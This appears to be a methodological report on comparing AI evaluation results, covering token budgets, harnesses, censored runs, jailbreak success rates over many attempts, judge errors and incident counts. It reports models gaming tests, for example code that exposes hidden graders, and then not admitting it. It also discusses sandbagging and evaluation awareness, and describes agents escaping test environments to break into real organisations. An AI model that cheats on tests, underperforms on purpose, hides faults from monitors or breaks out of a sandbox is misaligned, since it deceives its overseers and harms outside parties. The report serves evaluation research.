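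A small budget is most likely to lower scores on long tasks. AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task with the time a skilled person needs, and found that token use rises roughly in proportion to human time. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work would take billions. Token use varies a lot between individual tasks, and AISI has checked this trend only for cybersecurity and software. Where the trend holds, a fixed budget allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off long ones, so it lowers scores most for models that can do long tasks. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget can hide much of their lead over older ones and make progress look slower than it is.

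Other studies have found that the budget made little difference. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), AI agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to try to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools, and 21 of 60 runs hit the limit. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs and let them exceed it, the number of the 60 runs that produced something clearly worse than the underlying model fell only from 48 to 47. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports a joint testing exercise, also found that a larger budget had a negligible benefit for one model on a set of hacking tasks called Cybench. However, budgets in that exercise went no higher than 5 million tokens, so it could not have caught successes as late as AISI's. A reader can't tell whether a budget was large enough without looking at the runs.

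### Reading both models at the same budget

The best remedy is to compare the models at the largest budget both had. To do this, the reader needs a log of each run showing how many tokens had been used at the first success, how many were used in total and why the run ended. Published results rarely include even the basic limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of results for their benchmarks and found that 69% reported no token budget and 93% reported no step limit.

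Using the logs, the reader counts a task as solved only if the success came within the shared budget. The testers in the joint exercise did this with completed runs to simulate a range of smaller limits. Both logs must count tokens in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues counted everything the model read and wrote, while some published limits cover only what it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so its total token count can be many times its output.

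Estimating a smaller-budget score by truncating a long run also assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller limit. If the harness showed the model a budget of 50 million tokens, the model may have explored more slowly than it would have with 2.5 million. Evaluators can check this by rerunning a sample of tasks with the smaller budget.

In the invented example, the largest shared budget is the light audit's 2.5 million tokens per task. At that budget, Model A solved 30% of tasks and Model B, according to its log, had solved 28%. Model A therefore leads by two points, whereas Model B led by 15 points when its final score of 45% was used. If the set contains 100 tasks, Model A's lead is two tasks, which could easily be chance. Model A's score with 50 million tokens is unknown, and estimating it would take further assumptions or a new test.

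Suppose the log shows that Model B scored 41% at 25 million tokens, half the full budget. Its score then rose 4 points to 45% in the final doubling, a rate of 4 / log₁₀(2), or about 13 points per tenfold increase in budget. That is far above the 1-point threshold for a flat curve, so the auditors should report 45% as a lower bound on what Model B can do in this setup.

### Runs that stopped before they succeeded

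A run that reaches its token limit without success is censored, meaning that testers don't know whether it would have succeeded later. If all runs have the same limit and none stops early, censoring causes no difficulty below the limit, because testers know the status of every run there, but the runs provide no information above it.

Runs that stop at different points are harder to handle. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study at different times, and they use the Kaplan–Meier curve to deal with it. In AI tests, each time a run succeeds, the tester calculates the fraction of runs still going that did not succeed at that point. The tester then multiplies these fractions together to estimate the share still unsolved. Runs that stop for other reasons don't count in later fractions.

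In another invented case, a tester starts ten runs. Two succeed at 1 million tokens, which leaves 8/10 unsolved. At 2 million, a connection fault ends four of the remaining eight. One of the last four succeeds at 5 million, so the estimated share unsolved is 8/10 × 3/4, or 60%, and the estimated success rate by 5 million tokens is 40%. Counting the four interrupted runs as failures would give 3/10, or 30%. Excluding them would give 3/6, or 50%, which is too high because it removes only runs that had not succeeded by 2 million tokens.

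The 40% estimate assumes that the interrupted runs would have done as well as the ones that continued. One of the four that continued succeeded, so the estimate includes one assumed success among the four interrupted runs. That is reasonable if a connection fault interrupted them. If the tester had ended those runs because the model was repeating the same steps, probably none would have succeeded, and the true figure would be close to 30%.

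McFadyen and colleagues' harness stopped runs for this reason, ending a run when another model judged that the last three or more answers were all the same. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs ended this way on four of the five benchmarks, and 66% did on Terminal-Bench. A Kaplan–Meier curve that treated the unsuccessful runs among these as ordinary interruptions would have been far too optimistic. The researchers instead kept every run in the total and counted those that stopped without success as unsolved at all larger budgets. This method counts only observed successes, so it can understate what a model would have achieved had its runs continued.

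Wrong final answers need to be counted separately from unfinished runs, because a model that has submitted a wrong answer won't succeed later in the same run. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) treat correct and incorrect finishes as competing events, so the chances of being right, wrong and unfinished add up to 100% at every budget. In their example, a small model attempted the same mathematics problem three times. One attempt reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens, another reached a wrong answer after 3,032, and the third was still calculating when it hit the limit of 4,096.

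These methods are still new to AI testing. Jiang and colleagues used their method to predict performance on mathematics questions, and they cite earlier work that applied Kaplan–Meier to the length of models' responses. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the number of steps before an agent makes the move that ends its task, with a limit of 20 steps. None of this work compares two audits with different budgets. For such a comparison, a plain count at the shared budget is safer wherever the logs allow it. Kaplan–Meier is worth using only when runs stopped early for reasons unrelated to how well they were going.

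### What a success costs

A success rate also leaves out the cost of each success. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has proposed reporting cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It then rises, because more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

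In the invented example, Model A used at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt and succeeded 30% of the time, so it used at most 8.3 million tokens per success. Model B would have used at most 8.9 million per success if stopped at the same point. With the full 50 million, 55% of Model B's attempts failed. If those attempts used their whole budget, they alone accounted for 27.5 million tokens per attempt, averaged over all attempts, so Model B used at least 61 million tokens per success.

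The relevant budget depends on the user. Someone with many possible targets could make repeated short attempts and accept the failures, while someone who needs a particular hard task done may have to pay for long runs. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators recommends considering cost per success, since a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

### The same model in two harnesses

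Matching budgets doesn't remove differences between harnesses. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry only the notes it wrote from one request to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it could also keep its hidden reasoning, and compaction shortened long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs in brackets are for the whole test.

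| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. The higher scores also cost less at every setting, so a larger budget did not produce them. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but barely changed them in the other, where they were already near the ceiling.

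News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra's lead is still very large, but it is about 55 points instead of 92. The change of harness accounts for the other 37 points or so.

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it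 used about a sixth as many output tokens. The company also reports that GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction on OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises, which require long sequences of steps.

#### One shared harness, or the best one for each model?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that favours no company, and argues that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games through it. OpenAI replies that such a harness removes features that its models were trained with and its customers use, and recommends relying on tests that keep them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this, because keeping them tripled its score, but Sol's results show how far a model's score can fall without features it was trained to rely on.

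Testing every model in the same harness gives a controlled comparison, but it doesn't establish which model is more capable in general if the order might reverse in a different harness. A harness tailored to each model gives a better idea of what a customer or a well-equipped attacker would get. But the result then reflects both the model and its harness, so a company that put more work into its harness will look as if it had built a better model. Such a comparison is fair only if testers put similar effort into every model's setup.

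The disagreement is partly about which question to ask, so reporting both scores resolves much of it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses. A reader can be fairly confident in the ranking if a model leads with both, but if it leads with only one, the claim should name that harness.

For its time horizons, METR compromises by searching for a good harness in a similar way for each model, though the models may end up with different ones. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try a model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a suitable harness from a handful, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding tools. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate set and check whether it had enough tokens. Using separate tasks keeps them from picking a harness that just happens to do best on the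 final test.

Both invented audits used the same harness, so a difference in harness can't explain the gap between Model A and Model B the way it explains the gap between Astra's two scores. But if the harness has no compaction, Model B may not have been able to make good use of its 50 million tokens, and 45% would then understate its capability for a second reason.

### Successes that came from cheating

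Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR's two estimates of GPT-5.4's time horizon, about 13 hours and about 6, differed only in how it scored such runs. The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. For example, some of Sol's submissions included code designed to expose the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

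| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as in the runs where it didn't cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Getting past the test is as good as doing the task |

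The third treatment does not measure the ability to do the work. The first may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Leaving the runs out assumes, as a Kaplan–Meier curve does, that the missing cases would have turned out like the rest. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. For Sol, this treatment also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

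METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 are that long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Sol therefore ranks below Mythos Preview if cheating counts as failure and far above it otherwise. But even under METR's usual method, the interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to settle the order.

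For their scores to be comparable, two evaluators should apply the same scoring rule and look equally hard for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked afterwards, didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, so it would catch cases that an evaluator relying on the models' own accounts would miss. METR believes that the wording of the harness's prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

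In the invented example, the light audit covered only Model A's outputs, while the deep audit covered both Model B's outputs and its reasoning. If 3 points of Model A's 30% came from shortcuts that its auditors couldn't see, its score without them would be 27%, and Model B would lead at the shared budget.

### When the model may not be trying

Comparing budgets, harnesses and scoring rules assumes that the model is trying to succeed. But a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for example to avoid a high score that could delay its release. A larger token budget doesn't solve this, because the model can fail on purpose as easily with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. Its scores would stop rising early as the budget grew, and from the scores alone, evaluators couldn't distinguish it from a model that had reached the limit of its ability.

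Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo let the model know that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of these runs, found at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% of runs without the threat. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to answer honestly, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems of how the model would behave if it suspected nothing.

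METR saw something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Sol misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that the developer's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

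To look for sandbagging, evaluators need to vary what the model stands to lose from a high score, as Apollo did, and see its reasoning. The auditors in the invented light audit did neither, so they couldn't have told whether Model A was deliberately underperforming. Repeating the audit with 50 million tokens wouldn't change that.

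## Comparing attack success rates from different numbers of attempts

Testers usually count a harmful request as broken if any of their attempts at it succeeds, so the success rate depends heavily on how many attempts they make. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

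1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, this comes to 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticised an unequal comparison of two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals. Both were tested on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. The first attack had 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second had only one. The researchers who devised the first attack reported success rates of 89% for it and 31% for the second. The first attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these rates because it had so many more attempts.

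Chouldechova and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent the 160 requests, many of which they had found to be harmless, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each without a jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, whereas the original study had reported 31% with one attempt per request. That study had also tried 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts each, and the best of them reached 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness can come from the 50 attempts.

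The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine the success rate over many attempts. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 model settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% in nearly all the settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts was much higher in some settings than in others. It was higher where more of the requests had at least a small chance of succeeding. For example, a single-attempt rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case the rate over 49 attempts is also 20%. But if every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

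### What 10 attempts imply about 100

In the invented example, the light audit's attacks succeeded on 20% of requests to Model A within 10 attempts, and the deep audit's succeeded on 60% of requests to Model B within 100. If all requests are equally hard for Model A, each round of 10 attempts fails on 80% of the remaining requests. After ten rounds, 0.8^10, or 11%, would remain, so Model A's rate at 100 attempts would be 89%. If instead attacks always succeed on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, the rate stays at 20%.

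As long as attempts are independent, every other pattern falls between these two, because more requests stay unbroken when they differ in difficulty than when they are all equally hard. Model B's 60% is between 20% and 89%, so the published rates aren't enough to rank the models. Estimating Model B's rate at 10 attempts doesn't settle the ranking either, because it could be anything from 9% to 60%, which includes Model A's 20%.

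The deep audit's log can settle the comparison at 10 attempts without any forecasting. If the testers made all 100 attempts at every request, they can calculate how often a random 10 of them would have included a success. For a request with c successes in n attempts, the chance that k attempts drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A request that gave way in 5 of its 100 attempts counts as 0.42 of a broken request at 10 attempts. The average over all requests is Model B's 10-attempt rate. It is more precise than a count from the first 10 attempts alone, because it uses all 100.

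Testers who stopped at the first success, or who learned from earlier attempts, can't use this formula. They have to count the requests for which at least one of the first 10 attempts succeeded instead.

Suppose Model B's 10-attempt rate, calculated from the log, is 24%. The gap between the models then shrinks from 40 points to 4. If the set contains 100 requests, a difference of four requests could easily be chance. More attempts at the same requests wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because much of it comes from the small number of requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that if attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for the success rate on similar requests is 42% to 58%.

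Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. Evaluations with the same number of attempts can still differ in other ways, such as their software setup. They ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups, all with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

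### Forecasting from per-request data

Readers have to extrapolate if they have only the smaller audit's log, or if they want to know how often an attacker with more attempts than either audit would succeed. They commonly use a Beta distribution to model how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across requests. This is a curve over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They count the successes for each request, find the α and β that make those counts most likely, and average 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, over the fitted curve. When k is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to k^−α. With an α of 0.5, for example, ten times as many attempts reduce that share by about two-thirds.

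The table shows four invented patterns that would each give Model A a 20% attack success rate with 10 attempts per request, assuming 100 requests and 1,000 attempts in total.

| How requests vary | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Rate at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 22 | 89% |
| Some variation (α = 1, β = 40) | 24 | 71% |
| More variation (α = 0.2, β = 5.3) | 37 | 46% |
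| A fifth always succeed, the rest never | 200 | 20% |

If the light audit's log contained 200 successes, Model A would clearly do better than Model B at 100 attempts. But the first two patterns differ by only two expected successes, which chance could easily produce, even though their forecasts are 18 points apart. Model B's 60% lies between the second and third forecasts. So 10 attempts per request can rule out the extremes without showing which model would do better at 100.

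Forecasts from longer tests have done much better. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried the method on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their preferred version starts from the rate measured at n attempts and takes only α from the fitted curve:

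rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / N)^α

If α were 0.5 for Model B, its 60% at 100 attempts would become 1 − 0.4 × 0.32, or 87%, at 1,000.

The predictions were off by 1.66 points on average and by 6 points in the worst case. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points on average. It never predicted too high a rate, because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another with a single attempt but better by the 15th.

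In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) checked similar forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their Beta method matched or beat earlier ones in every setting they tried. One of those earlier methods plots success rates against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. This can go wrong if most requests are moderately hard and a few are very hard. The slope depends on the moderately hard requests until testers have broken them, and then on the very hard ones. A short test may end before the slope changes.

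Kazdan and colleagues therefore suggest using extra attempts on the requests where every attempt so far has failed. Whether attempts on an easy request succeed 25% or 75% of the time makes almost no difference at 100 attempts, because at least one will succeed either way.

A Beta forecast can also fail. The fitted curve implies that the model will answer every request given enough attempts, so the forecast climbs towards 100% even if the model would never answer some of them. The fit also holds only for one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. If the provider notices a stream of similar requests and blocks the account, the later attempts in the forecast will never happen.

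#### Forecasts for queries nobody has tried

A developer may also want to predict whether a failure that never appeared in testing will appear once users have sent many more queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce the unwanted behaviour. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extended it to predict the highest probability among a much larger number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

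If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That may be enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely at scale, but it is too coarse to rank two models with similar risks. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one exact response, which takes little compute. A smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any response containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

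Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts relying on ten queries are sensitive to which queries are in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. The newer tests by Feng, Kazdan and their colleagues involve repeated attempts at the same requests, so their success doesn't confirm this method.

### When every attempt fails

An attack can still have some chance of success even if every attempt in a test fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of 2.95%, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than about 3%. For other numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient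 in a trial had it.

Even if all of the first 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be at the limit of 2.95%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose testers make 10 attempts at each of 10 requests and all of them fail. If attempts always succeed on some requests and never on others, repeating them adds no information, so the testers have in effect run only 10 trials. Up to 26% of similar requests could then be vulnerable.

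The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success fails for a skilled attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a different chance at each attempt, and after many failures can discover a method that works reliably. A hundred failures by an automated method put an upper bound on that method's likely success rate, but they are weak evidence about how often a person who adapts would succeed. The forecasts by Kazdan, Jones and their colleagues exclude such attackers for this reason.

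### How long experts need

Against attackers who adapt, the time until the first success is a more useful measure than the success rate. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives these times for two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, so recording only whether its experts could break each system would have shown no difference between these two.

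A search that ends without success is a censored result, like a run that reaches its token limit. If the experts had stopped after 5 hours, the correct entry for the second system would have been "more than 5 hours". Recording it as secure would have been wrong, since they succeeded after a little over 2 more hours of work.

If the chance of success per hour is roughly constant, testers can estimate it by dividing the number of successes by the total hours of searching, including unsuccessful searches. Suppose one expert succeeds after 2 hours, another succeeds after 6, and a third runs out of time after 10. The estimate is two successes in 18 hours, or one per 9 hours. Leaving out the third expert would give one per 4 hours, which would make the safeguards look less than half as strong.

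The chance of success may not be constant across attempts, since experts try their best ideas first and also learn as they go. A Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't assume a constant chance, but it takes many searches to draw a useful one.

A comparison based on one search per system is very uncertain, because either search may have been lucky or unlucky. If each of the two published times comes from one search and the hourly chance of success is constant, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from just above 1 to about 1,600. A real improvement is more likely than the times alone indicate, because the expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability, while the second required a new jailbreak. The testers may also have become more skilled in the meantime, in which case the ratio understates the improvement.

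The times taken to break models are comparable only when the requests and the attackers are similar. UK AISI found that the same model could take much longer to break for biological misuse than for other kinds of request, and it expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

In the invented example, suppose the light audit's team searched for a universal jailbreak in Model A for 40 hours and found none. The deep audit's two teams each found one in Model B, after 60 and 110 hours. None of the three searches had succeeded by 40 hours, so the results give no sign that Model A is harder to break, even though a headline saying that testers broke Model B and not Model A would be true.

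### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The calculations so far take every decision by the judge as correct. Two numbers describe how often it errs. Its true positive rate is the share of forbidden responses that it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The rate that testers observe is then

observed = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

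and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet it reports a success rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. These figures imply that it flags 90% of forbidden responses and 30% of acceptable ones from the first system, and 76% and 16% from the second. The correction gives 50% for both: (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for the first and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for the second. Testers therefore need both of the judge's error rates for each system, because its overall accuracy is not enough to make the correction.

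Real judges disagree enough to change rankings. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by a judge based on ChatGPT, which reversed the models' order. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on nearly 5.3 million responses and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

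The success rates reported by automated scanners, which run many kinds of attack, also depend on how responses are judged. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, on three models. They scored the same responses with Garak's own judges, most of which follow simple rules, and with a language model. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six. Depending on the judge, reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction.

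Erez and colleagues then used a second language model to check the decisions and choose better judges, which raised accuracy, measured as agreement with the second model, from 72% to 89%. They found the second model reliable when they compared its decisions with human ones, but any mistakes it shares with the judges would still inflate both figures.

False positives inflate the reported success rate more as the number of attempts grows, because the judge has more responses it could wrongly flag. Suppose a model never gives a forbidden response and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals at random. The reported success rate would be about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. In practice the errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the effect smaller. Missed successes matter less when there are more attempts, since the judge may catch a later success on the same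 request.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking for false positives by hand, especially in tests with many attempts. This can take little work under the usual counting rule, because once a person has confirmed one success for a request, the other flagged responses to it can't change the result.

If checking every flagged request is impractical, testers can have people label a sample and apply the correction. They should measure the judge's error rates per request, not per attempt, using the same number of attempts as the published rate. Suppose the check in the invented example covers 10 attempts per request. For Model A, the judge flags 85% of the requests where an attack really succeeded and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For Model B, which writes longer refusals, the rates are 90% and 12%.

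| Invented example, 10 attempts | Observed | Correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) | 19% |
| Model B | 24% | (0.24 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) | 15% |

Model B now has the lower rate, but the sample adds uncertainty. If Model A's 5% error rate came from 5 errors in 100 unbroken requests, its 95% interval is about 2% to 11%. Model A's corrected rate could then be from 12% to 22%, a range that includes Model B's 15%. At 10 attempts, the auditors have no good evidence that either model resists attack better, although the published rates were 20% and 60%.

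## Comparing counts of flaws and incidents

A count of flaws can't be compared with a known total. A tester whose attacks succeed on 20 of 100 requests knows that they failed on the other 80, but an auditor who finds 10 flaws doesn't know how many the model has. A low count may therefore mean that the model has few flaws or that the audit missed most of them.

Medical researchers call this problem surveillance bias, and a well-studied example is blood clots after surgery. Many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so whether a hospital records one often depends on whether a doctor orders a scan. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined hospitals' clot rates, which were already public and would soon affect hospitals' pay. The study used insurance claims for 954,926 stays for one of 11 major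 operations at 2,786 US hospitals. It sorted the hospitals into quarters by how often they scanned, and adjusted the clot rates for the patients' risks. The quarter that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

Higher clot rates could also lead to more scanning, since doctors order scans when they suspect clots. But the hospitals that scanned most recorded about one clot for every 12 scans, compared with one for every 6 at those that scanned least, as we would expect if the first group also scanned patients with weaker signs. Hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than the rest (95.5% against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between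 hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated the analysis with clinical records and found that scanning was the dominant driver of clot rates and that no other hospital characteristic had a significant association with them. Neither study assigned scans at random, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from detection.

Healio (2013), a medical news site, quotes the researchers' summary of the problem: "the more you look, the more you find". A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might have chosen one that seldom looked for clots. A hospital could also improve its published record by scanning less. Bilimoria and colleagues warned that such measures "might perversely encourage the wrong practices" (Kauffman, *More Post-Op VTE Imaging Lowers Hospital Quality Measure*).

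### Incident counts at AI companies

AI companies' incident reports raise the same problem. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected it only after it was over and the FBI knew about it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes a lawsuit, later filed by California, which says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and that OpenAI took the activity for part of the evaluation.

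OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, explained to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them" (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

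The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs under review, because one incident, an attack on a single company, spanned four runs. Checking a random tenth of the runs would therefore have missed all three incidents 53% of the time. If each incident had involved only one run, the figure would have been 73%.

Even the full review missed an incident. Anthropic later explained that the AI agent it used to search the transcripts had overlooked some tests with internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, and among them was a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's count had risen from zero to four within weeks, although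 all four incidents had happened before anyone started looking.

Meta disclosed one incident on 5 August. Irregular, which ran the test, had accidentally given a Meta model internet access. The company told Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, that the fault was exactly the one Anthropic had reported. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests that Irregular had built, and OpenAI has disclosed a similar misconfiguration by the same firm. One contractor's mistake therefore appears in three companies' records. A developer that hired a different contractor would have avoided it, regardless of how its models behaved.

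| Company | Public count | What set off the search | How much it covered | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 in July, later 4 | OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 runs, later about 481 million transcripts | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| OpenAI | 19 by mid-October | The Hugging Face intrusion | Unknown | Unauthorised behaviour of many kinds |
| Meta | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | A break-in at an outside service |

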